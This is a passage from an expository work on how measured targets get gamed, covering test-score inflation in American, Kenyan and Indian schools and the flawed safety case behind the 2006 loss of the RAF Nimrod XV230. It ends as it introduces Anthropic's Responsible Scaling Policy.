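The audits checked whether roads contained the rocks, and the cameras checked whether teachers were in the classroom, where they have to be to teach. Both checks were close to the goal and hard to fake without doing much of the work. A school in Madhya Pradesh, by contrast, could write and upload a plan without changing a single lesson. The overseers in Java and in the camera trial also followed through, so village heads and teachers had something to lose.

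These programmes differed in many other ways, including who employed the workers and how hard the job was, so comparing them cannot show how much each feature mattered. The nurse programme provides the clearest evidence about the effect of penalties, because the same monitoring worked while penalties were likely and stopped working once nurses could avoid them.

Adding penalties to the Madhya Pradesh ratings might have helped, but it could also have made the ratings less honest. Assessors were free to fail 91 per cent of schools when a bad rating had no consequences. If a bad rating could have ended a principal's career, schools would have pressed assessors to be generous, and some assessors would probably have given in. A camera's clock can't be pressured in this way, but it can only show that the teacher came to school. Overseers usually use tests to find out whether pupils are learning,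 and test-based accountability puts the pressure on the teachers who prepare pupils for them.

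## Teaching to the test

American schools have had to prove themselves through pupils' test scores for decades. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required every state to test pupils in reading and mathematics each year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school. Each state set a pass mark, called proficiency, and schools were supposed to get every pupil over it by 2014. The tests were called high-stakes because a school that kept missing its yearly targets had to let pupils transfer elsewhere and could eventually have its staff or management replaced.

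### A test as a sample

A test lasts an hour or two, so it can cover only a small part of what pupils should know. Officials use the score to estimate how well pupils know the rest, much as a pollster questions a thousand voters to learn about millions. The estimate is sound only if pupils know the untested part about as well as the tested part.

Suppose a mathematics course has 100 topics and a pupil knows 50 of them. On a test with one question on each of 20 randomly chosen topics, the pupil will get about 10 right answers, or 50 per cent, matching the share of the course the pupil knows. The teacher now has time to teach 10 more topics. If the teacher chooses them without knowing what will be on the test, the pupil will know 60 topics and score about 60 per cent. If the teacher can guess the 20 tested topics and teaches the 10 that the pupil is missing, the pupil will also know 60 topics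 but will score 100 per cent. If the teacher finds the time by dropping revision, and the pupil forgets 10 untested topics, the pupil will still score 100 per cent but will know only 50 topics, the same number as before.

Nobody in this example cheated, and every question was about something pupils ought to learn. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, argued in Education Week (2008) that a test can match the curriculum perfectly and still produce inflated scores if teachers neglect other important material. He thinks the underlying problem is predictability, because teachers can coach pupils only for a test they know something about in advance. Texas released its test questions every year in the 1990s, and the next year's questions were very similar.

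### Ways to raise a score

Teachers and principals under pressure can raise scores in several ways, and only some of them displace the goal.

| Practice | Effect on learning | Is it displacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more or teaching better | Rises along with the score | No |
| Taking time from untested subjects | Rises in tested subjects, falls in others | Yes, if the lost learning was worth more |
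| Concentrating on likely questions | Rises for those topics, may fall for the rest | Yes, if the neglected topics mattered more |
| Coaching on the test's format | Hardly changes | Yes, beyond a short introduction |
| Choosing which pupils to help or test | Depends on who gets less help | Yes, if pupils who needed help lose it |
| Changing or supplying answers | Does not change | Inflated evidence, with little teaching time lost |

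Some practice with the test format is reasonable, since a child who has never filled in a multiple-choice sheet may score lower than their knowledge warrants. A tenth practice paper, though, probably teaches the child little. Moving class time between subjects is harder to judge. A school whose pupils can't read may be right to give up an hour of science for reading, and legislators who chose to test reading presumably wanted schools to prioritize it.

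Schools judged on their pass rate have an incentive to focus on pupils just below the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and, in a class of 30, ten pupils score 30, ten score 58 and ten score 85. Three extra points for each pupil in the middle group would double the number who pass, from 10 to 20, but raise the class average by only one point. Twenty extra points for each of the weakest pupils would raise the average by almost seven points, but none of them would pass, so the school would get no credit for the improvement.

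### How an audit test exposes inflation

Researchers check whether higher scores reflect more knowledge by looking at how pupils do on an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to coach for. In the United States this is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils in each state. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, outsiders run the test, and no school receives a score.

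Suppose that over four years a state's average score rises by 0.4 standard deviations on its own high-stakes test but by only 0.1 on the audit test. The first gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the original distribution to about the 66th, and the second to about the 54th. Three-quarters of the reported gain, or 0.3 standard deviations, did not carry over to the audit test.

Inflation may account for only part of the 0.3. If the state's curriculum includes topics that the audit test leaves out, pupils could learn enough to gain 0.2 on the state test and only 0.1 on the audit test. Inflation would then account for the remaining 0.2. Pupils may also try harder on the test that matters to them.

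The gap also cannot show whether the testing policy worked, which requires comparing the audit gain with gains in places that had no such policy. If audit scores there also rose by 0.1, the policy added nothing. If they stayed the same, the policy may have raised learning by 0.1, even though the state's own test exaggerated the gain fourfold.

### Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced KIRIS, a demanding test that included written answers, and paid rewards to schools that improved enough. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared pupils' progress on KIRIS with their progress on NAEP. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) did the same for the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), which pupils had to pass to graduate and which affected how the state judged teachers and schools. The gains below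 are in standard deviations.

| State, subject and grade | Years | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Kentucky, mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Texas, reading, grade 4 | 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

The Texas ranges cover different racial and ethnic groups. Kentucky's gains were about four times as large on its own test as on NAEP, where they were similar to the national gains. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit for their schools' early gains than improved knowledge.

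The two tests also showed opposite trends in the score gap between black and white pupils in Texas. Between 1994 and 1998, the gap widened slightly on NAEP but shrank on the TAAS to about half the NAEP gap. Officials had celebrated the narrowing gap as part of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority pupils may have spent more time preparing for the TAAS. They add that the TAAS may have been too easy for the best pupils, who couldn't score above full marks, and that this alone would make the gap look smaller.

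Klein and colleagues had become suspicious after giving three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But schools' TAAS averages had correlations of only −0.07 to 0.21 with their averages on these tests, so they were almost useless for predicting how well a school did on the other three. Twenty schools from one part of the state are too few for general conclusions, and the researchers did not draw any.

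Texas pupils did learn more in at least one subject. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-graders' NAEP mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, well above the national increase. A few months before Klein and colleagues' report, another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein worked, had published a favourable report on Texas's NAEP scores. That team compared the scores of similar pupils in different states, while Klein and colleagues examined whether gains on the TAAS could be trusted. Texas could have had both good schools and a misleading test, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes them as in direct conflict.

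### Chicago's pass marks

From 1996, Chicago required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score before they could move up, and put schools with very low scores on probation. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, compared results with earlier trends in the city and with other large Midwestern cities. Mathematics and reading scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on a state exam that had few consequences. After examining individual questions, Jacob concluded that the gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort by pupils. Teachers also spent less time on science and social studies, placed more pupils in special education, and made some pupils repeat a year before they reached a grade that required a minimum score.

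*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who had tampered with pupils' test answers. Tampering tends to leave the same block of answers on several pupils' sheets. The class's scores also tend to jump and then fall back the next year, when the pupils have another teacher. From signs like these, the paper estimated that cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and found that it became noticeably more common after quite small changes in incentives. When the city later retested selected classes under supervision, scores fell steeply in the suspected classes, while classes with large but unsuspicious gains mostly kept them.

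If 5 per cent of classrooms gained half a standard deviation by cheating, the citywide average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations. The harm to individual pupils is greater. A child who needs summer school may not get it if a teacher has changed the child's wrong answers.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examined who benefited from No Child Left Behind in Chicago. It compared fifth-graders tested in 2002, just after the law came in, with fifth-graders who had taken the same state exam a year earlier and had similar third-grade scores. It also examined the city's own 1996 reform. In both cases, pupils in the middle of the range made noticeable gains, but the weakest pupils did not. The pass mark varied between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near it. Teaching a child who will fail anyway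 doesn't raise the pass rate, so an overseer who checks only that rate won't see the work. The results don't show that the reforms left the weakest pupils worse off.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in rural western Kenya, half of which a charity had randomly selected for a two-year prize scheme. Teachers in the schools with the best or most improved district exam results won prizes worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. To stop schools from keeping weak pupils at home, the scheme gave absent pupils low scores.

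More pupils sat the exams, and their scores rose, but scores on exams not tied to the prizes did not. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they came to school no more often and set no more homework. The pupils' advantage had disappeared by the year after the scheme ended, as one would expect if they had mainly learned how to pass the prize exams.

This is good evidence that the prizes inflated scores, but weaker evidence of displacement, because the preparation sessions were extra and pupils did no worse on the other exams. The charity wanted to improve learning and mostly improved exam technique, but the pupils probably lost little.

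### Gains outside the high-stakes test

In 2011, a National Research Council panel reviewed the evidence on test-based incentives and warned that schools facing sanctions tend to teach test-taking strategies or drill pupils closest to the pass mark (Education Week, 2011). The panel put more weight on low-stakes tests, where it found small gains. Some of the largest gains, at about 0.08 standard deviations, came from programmes that held schools responsible, and these were mostly in elementary mathematics. Education Next's *The NRC Judges Test-Based Accountability* objected that the report would mislead casual readers. The complaint has some force, since even 0.08 could be worth a lot if it applied to millions of children at little cost.

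Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, found a larger gain. They compared changes in NAEP scores in states where the law first made schools accountable for test scores with changes in states that had such accountability before 2002, where the law changed less. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Both weak and strong pupils gained. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved somewhat, especially among low achievers, but fourth-grade reading scores did not.

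NAEP has no stakes for schools, so coaching for a state test is unlikely to explain a gain this large. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups of states would have followed similar trends without the law. Jacob also found the test-specific gains in Chicago, but the two results concern different policies and tests.

*Under Pressure*, by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, compares very similar schools in different states, where one school was in danger of failing and the other was safe because each state had its own rules. Pressure from the law made teachers feel less secure in their jobs and moved time away from whole-class teaching towards specialist teachers in the tested subjects. Yet the effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and their achievement in reading, mathematics and science were positive or neutral.

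*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) is one of the few studies to follow pupils into adult life. It covers Texans who attended high school in the 1990s, when the state rated each school mainly by its pupils' pass rates on the TAAS. The required pass rates kept rising, so a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. This let the researchers compare pupils from different years at the same school.

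Pupils did better on the tests when their school was at risk of the lowest rating, "Low-Performing". They were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and at age 25 they earned about 1 per cent more. Pupils who had struggled on earlier tests benefited the most. There was no overall benefit in schools that were close to earning the higher rating of "Recognized", and their low-scoring pupils later had less education and much lower earnings. These schools had placed more of their low-scoring pupils in special education, where scores did not count towards the rating at the time.

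A school in danger of the lowest rating had so many failing pupils that it could escape only by getting a good number of them to pass. A school trying to be rated "Recognized" had fewer failing pupils, so it could improve its pass rate by exempting some of them from the test. Unlike inflated scores, these exemptions did pupils harm that lasted for years.

In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) tested bonuses for teachers in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. They randomly assigned 100 schools to bonuses based on each teacher's own pupils, 100 to bonuses based on the whole school, and 100 to no bonus. Teachers earned more as their pupils' average scores in mathematics and language improved, so every pupil's progress counted. A typical bonus was about 3 per cent of annual pay.

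After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. Teachers earned no bonuses for science or social studies, yet pupils were ahead in those subjects too, by 0.11 and 0.18. The tests included both routine questions like those in the textbooks and unfamiliar ones that required understanding, and pupils improved on both kinds.

### How both sets of results can be true

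The Kenyan and Indian bonuses were similar in size, since 21 to 43 per cent of a month's pay is roughly 2 to 4 per cent of a year's. Unlike the camera trial, neither scheme improved teachers' attendance. But Indian teachers reported giving extra classes and setting more homework, whereas Kenyan teachers added only exam preparation. The Indian tests were also harder to coach for. The test questions are a plausible explanation for the difference, but comparing the trials can't prove it because the two countries have different school systems.

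The Indian results also suggest that tested and untested subjects supported each other, perhaps because a child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model supports using a reward in that case. In Chicago, where teachers spent less time on science, the subjects may have competed for time instead.

Mathematics and reading also respond differently to teaching. Children learn most of their arithmetic at school, so better or longer lessons can raise scores on any arithmetic test. Reading comprehension depends more on vocabulary and general knowledge, which children pick up over years and partly at home. This fits Dee and Jacob's finding that scores rose in mathematics but not in reading, and may explain why fourth-grade mathematics was the subject in which Texas beat the national trend on NAEP.

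The Texas testing programme had both inflated scores and real benefits. Klein and colleagues found that large gains on its test, the TAAS, overstated what fourth- and eighth-graders had learned. Deming and colleagues studied older pupils in the same decade and found that pressure from the TAAS helped pupils at some high schools get to college. A legislator who relied on the TAAS alone would have overestimated the benefit and missed the pupils who lost out, but might have abolished something that helped others if they had looked only at the inflation.

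### What happened when the stakes fell

In 2012, the federal government began to relax No Child Left Behind by giving many states waivers from its targets. In December 2015, Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the tests but let states decide most of what to do about weak schools. With less pressure on schools, the gap between state test and NAEP scores should have narrowed if the pressure had been inflating state scores, and NAEP scores should have suffered if it had been helping pupils learn.

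The best recent evidence comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026). It compares two-year changes on state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024, measured in standard deviations. It leaves out any state test whose scale or pass mark changed in between, and treats the pandemic years separately.

| Period | NAEP | State tests | Gap | State results compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | +0.026 | +0.094 | 0.068 | 133 |
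| 2011–13 | +0.033 | +0.043 | 0.009 | 142 |
| 2013–15 | −0.033 | +0.053 | 0.086 | 26 |
| 2015–17 | −0.013 | +0.023 | 0.036 | 105 |
| 2017–19 | −0.035 | +0.019 | 0.055 | 93 |
| 2022–24 | −0.006 | +0.044 | 0.049 | 129 |

State tests exaggerated progress, relative to NAEP, by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Kentucky was an extreme case, as its gap in fourth-grade mathematics had been about 0.22 every two years. The average gap would still add up to 0.25 over a decade, though states change their tests so often that few keep one that long.

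The gap did not clearly narrow after the law changed. It averaged 0.051 over the whole period and 0.047 from 2015 onwards. One reason may be that states still published their results and often still used them to rate schools. Another may be that some of the gap was never inflation, since, as Reardon and colleagues point out, pupils may really have made more progress on the material their state had chosen to teach. Single comparisons are unreliable, because the typical error in one state's two-year NAEP change is about as large as the average gap.

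NAEP scores rose until 2013 and then fell. Some supporters of accountability attribute the fall to the weaker law, which fits the timing but does not fit the pattern across subjects very well. Dee and Jacob had found the old law's main benefit in fourth-grade mathematics, so scores in that subject should have suffered most. Instead, they rose by an average of 0.018 every two years in the periods from 2015 onwards, while fourth-grade reading scores fell by 0.036. Recovery from the pandemic may account for some of the rise in mathematics. Many other things changed nationwide at the same time, including the curriculum and children's use of phones, and no group of states kept the old law for comparison.

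In November 2024, Massachusetts voters lowered the stakes for pupils, though not for schools, by abolishing the rule that pupils had to pass the state's tests to graduate from high school. In 2025, the share of tenth-graders who met the state's standard fell in both English and mathematics. These pupils may have learned less, or they may have put less effort into a test that no longer decided whether they graduated. In Chicago, Jacob had found that scores rose partly because pupils tried harder when the test began to matter. An audit test that had never counted for anything could help separate the two explanations.

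### Tests that are harder to coach for

Another way to reduce inflation, besides lowering the stakes, is to use one set of tests for decisions about individual pupils and another for decisions about schools, as Klein and colleagues suggest. Outsiders could give the second set to a sample of pupils. No pupil needs a complete score, so each can answer different questions, and together they can cover far more of the subject. In the example of the 100 topics, a teacher who knows that all 100 will appear somewhere in the class has no reason to pick out 20. But sampling makes the results less precise for a small school, where only a few pupils might answer questions on each topic.

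Changing the test questions would not stop schools judged by pass rates from neglecting weak pupils. Counting every pupil's progress, as the Indian bonuses did, gives teachers a reason to help a child far below the pass mark. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) also recommends targets that schools can reach, several measures of performance, and a larger role for professional judgement. Relying more on judgement brings back some of the discretion that tests were meant to limit, and schools can also mislead visiting inspectors.

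According to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), test designers have tended to check first that a score describes a pupil well and leave its use for judging schools as a separate, later question. The chapter recommends planning for that use from the start, since it so often follows. A state could do this cheaply by including some unfamiliar questions in its test each year. If pupils improved on the familiar questions but not on the new ones, officials would have an early warning without waiting for NAEP.

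## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

An air force cannot check its aircraft for the risk of catastrophic fire the way a state can check its test scores against NAEP, because an aircraft with a fatal flaw may fly safely for decades. Regulators of dangerous industries therefore often ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned one for the Nimrod, the Royal Air Force's maritime reconnaissance aircraft, and it was complete by 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

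### Where safety cases came from

British safety law once consisted largely of specific rules, which officials added industry by industry after accidents. These rules kept falling behind the technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set broad goals and let employers work out how to meet them, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. The act did not require safety cases, but they spread through high-risk industries as a way for companies to show they had met the goals. A 1965 law had already required them for nuclear sites.

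On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made recommendations that led to compulsory safety cases for offshore platforms in 1992. Cullen thought the operator should use the case to demonstrate safety to itself as well as to the regulator, and that the operator and regulator should keep discussing it.

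Safety cases put the burden on operators and manufacturers partly because they know more than the regulator. *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists this "knowledge imbalance" among the motives for the method. A regulator who writes detailed rules can cover only the dangers the regulator has thought of. By 2003 all of Britain's major-hazard industries had to produce safety cases (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003, *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*). Makers of railway systems, cars and some medical devices now write them too. Some AI companies have also adopted the idea, although Anthropic has since moved from safety cases to risk reports.

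### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. The people preparing the case break this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. In an example from the Military Aviation Authority, one of the smaller claims is that the aircrew are competent. The argument is that they have trained for the task, have flown recently enough to stay in practice, and pass regular assessments. Flying logbooks provide evidence of recent flying. But a logbook may be out of date, so the case also needs evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month.

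The logbook is by-product evidence, since crews keep one anyway. It proves nothing in particular without an argument for why it matters, and that argument would be only an assertion if the logbook didn't support it.

The same method works for a fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fuel gets into a compartment on one flight in 1,000, then ignites one time in 100, and the extinguishing system fails one time in 100. The aircraft would burn on one flight in 10 million. Now suppose the compartment has no extinguishing system and contains a pipe so hot that fuel ignites one time in ten. The aircraft would burn on one flight in 10,000, which is a thousand times as often. A reviewer can check the multiplication from an office, but someone has to look inside the compartment to know which numbers to use.

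### The loss of XV230

On the Nimrod, a pipe called the cross-feed duct carried very hot air through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment beside a fuel tank. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning system fed by the duct, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling.

Nimrod XV230 took on fuel from a tanker over Helmand on 2 September 2006. Within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another bay. The pilots sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not reach the part of the fuselage where the fire was, and it had no automatic extinguishers (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*).

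Investigators agreed that the duct had ignited the fuel but were less sure where the fuel had come from. The RAF's board of inquiry thought a leaking pipe coupling and an overflow during refuelling equally likely. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the later independent review, judged an overflow more likely. In an overflow, fuel would have come out of a valve in front of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through the joints. If he was right, nothing on the aircraft had broken, and the valve and the duct were both working as designed.

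### How the ministry got its safety case

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) reported the findings of Haddon-Cave's two-year inquiry. The safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

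According to the review's executive summary, reposted by Parallel Project Training as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". For many of them, its staff had written little more than a recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified. The summary also says that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

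The customer could have found this out by reading the reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the signing took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself, including H73, which it rated "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

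The day after the review came out, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

### How "safe anyway" shaped the search

The Nimrod Review blames the safety case's flaws on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone who believes this will think the job is to write down why the aircraft is safe. They will look for a reason to think each hazard is under control, and stop after finding one. Old design documents are full of such reasons, so they will see little need to visit the airfield. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had no part in drawing up the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

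The table, based on the Military Aviation Authority's account, compares the safety case with the aircraft.

| Subject | In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| When the cross-feed duct was hot | Only while starting engines | Routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation on the hot-air pipes | Kept the surfaces cooler than the air inside | Had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
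| Leaks from fuel couplings | Once in a million flying hours | About 30 a year by 1988 |
| Fire protection in the bay | Detectors and extinguishers | Neither |

Each mistake gave people less reason to notice the others. Worn insulation hardly matters if the pipe is cold in flight. A hot pipe matters less if fuel almost never leaks, and extinguishers make all of these problems seem less urgent. A pilot could have corrected the first line of the table in a minute, and a mechanic could have done the same for the third. If the leak rate was meant for a whole aircraft, about 3,400 Nimrods would have had to fly continuously to produce 30 leaks a year.

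Because of the same assumption, the team saw an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. In November 2004 an air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which the review says should have been a "wake-up call". The rupture would have given a team that thought the aircraft might be dangerous a reason to go back to H73, but this team already had a list of hazards to close.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. At least three Nimrods had already crashed for other reasons, including bird strikes and a stall at low height. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about 15 years when the safety case was finished. If that equipment had given the fleet a 5 per cent chance of a fatal fire each year, the chance of 15 years without one would still have been 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would have been 74 per cent.

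Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Inquiries often find warnings obvious in hindsight, as Munro said of those into child deaths, but in this case H73 was listed before anyone died, so the finding is strong evidence that the safety case failed at its purpose. It is weaker evidence that having a safety case was worse than having none, because without one the duct would have been just as hot and perhaps nobody would have listed it as a hazard. The harm came from false reassurance and from losing what the review calls the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

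Cost-cutting had also taken some of the attention that the Nimrod needed, and less paperwork would not have restored it. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, records that the part of the ministry responsible for supporting the aircraft had a goal of cutting its costs by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that getting ahead had once depended on airworthiness, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget".

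### Safety work and the safety of work

The Nimrod team spent four years on safety activities without making the aircraft safer. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. Safety work is whatever an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as training sessions, risk assessments and audits. They argue that it is primarily a performance, which may prevent injuries but also serves other purposes.

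One of those purposes is to prove safety to outsiders, which Rae and Provan call demonstrated safety. The others are to affirm that the organisation values safety (social), to set and follow clear rules (administrative) and to change the workplace (physical). Moving a hot pipe would be physical safety work, and writing a report about it would be mostly demonstrated safety. The four categories are useful for asking how a safety department spends its time, even if a hostile blog post, *Smoke Screen Safety*, is right that safety is none of these things and consists of helping people tackle risk.

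In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that the safety professionals they studied concentrated on the administrative, demonstrated and social kinds of safety work, struggled to bring about physical changes within their organisations, and often could not say what a task was for. This is good evidence of a shift to visible work in the places they observed, but it doesn't show whether more people got hurt.

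Auditors can reinforce the shift. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, a former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. More recently, crews in Norwegian shipping and fish farming told researchers that companies bought ready-made safety systems that were sure to satisfy an auditor but did not fit the vessel. Captains complained that the forms took time from sailing it. Interviews like these can't establish how common the problem is, and auditors do sometimes inspect the work itself, as Olken's did with the roads in Java.

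### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is the method as well as how people use it. Her best-known criticism, in Leveson (2016), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who must argue that a system is safe will search for reasons why it is. A regulator who reads their argument may start thinking the same way instead of challenging it.

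The Nimrod fits this description closely, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes how much Leveson's list of problems resembles Haddon-Cave's. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have shown that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Diagrams may make the problem worse, because engineers often draw the argument as a tree of boxes with the conclusion, that the system is safe, already written in the top one. Haddon-Cave has seen such diagrams that were yards long.

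Defenders reply that the bias is not unique to safety cases. In the mailing-list post *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer from it "in spades", since they too assess evidence compiled by others. Another post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no sign of systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. These are experienced people's impressions rather than measurements, and both systems could be biased.

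Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some of the objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases after the design is finished. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but add that one could ask the same hard questions of every other safety activity. That is true, but it doesn't show that a safety case is worth paying for. A direct test would be to plant known flaws in a design and see whether reviewers find more of them with a safety case or with the evidence alone.

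Haddon-Cave ultimately defends safety cases. In his 2017 speech, he listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases, but he also called them "invaluable" when people use them properly, because they provide a structure for thinking about what could go wrong.

### What the offshore record can show

The North Sea record, which supporters can cite, is only weak evidence that the regime works. No fire or explosion on a British platform there has killed close to 167 people since the regime began in 1992, but disasters on that scale were rare before then too. If one would otherwise have happened every 25 years on average, the chance of having none in the 34 years from 1992 to 2026 would still be about 26 per cent.

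Smaller accidents and gas leaks happen often enough to count, so a fall in them would be better evidence, but it would still be hard to attribute to safety cases. The regulations applied to the whole British industry, so there was no group of platforms without safety cases for comparison. Operators also had strong reasons to improve their equipment and training after the Piper Alpha fire, whatever documents the regulator required. The record is consistent with safety cases having worked, but also with their having contributed little to changes already under way.

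### Shorter cases, operators and opponents

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind everyone that they are about managing risk and should not assume safety. They should be succinct, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. The armed forces should write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

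A shorter safety case would have helped with the Nimrod, because it could have stated "40 per cent of hazards open" in one line that a busy official might have read. But a complex aircraft still requires a vast amount of evidence, and a summary can leave out the awkward parts.

Ownership by operators addresses a different weakness, which is that consultants may never have seen the aircraft and, according to Haddon-Cave, often padded their reports to justify the invoice. Crews know how the aircraft really flies and are the ones who die if the case is wrong. But an air force also wants its aircraft available, and an officer who finds a risk intolerable may have to ground the fleet. That pressure distorts judgement in-house as easily as at a contractor. The ministry therefore kept the regulator organisationally separate from the officers who own the safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's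 manual also deliberately omits a template, so that nobody can fill one in without thinking.

Leveson's remedy for confirmation bias is to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. For the dry bay, they would have had to make the best case that it would catch fire. They could have found a source of fuel in the leak records, and any crew member could have told them that a source of heat was present for the whole flight. They would then have checked whether the bay had fire extinguishers.

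A contrary argument can also become a formality, particularly if its author works for the company that wants approval. Kelly advises that regulators need people with the skill to criticise a safety case, a need organisations tend to overlook when they hire people to write one. The Nimrod already had a nominally independent adviser, QinetiQ, which could sign without reading the reports because it only had to provide a signature. An adviser who had to submit a written case against the aircraft would at least have needed to open them.

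## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for proving the safety of models it had not yet built. The Ministry of Defence, by contrast, asked for proof that the Nimrod was safe when the aircraft had already been flying for 30 years. Anthropic's policy was the first framework of its kind from a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

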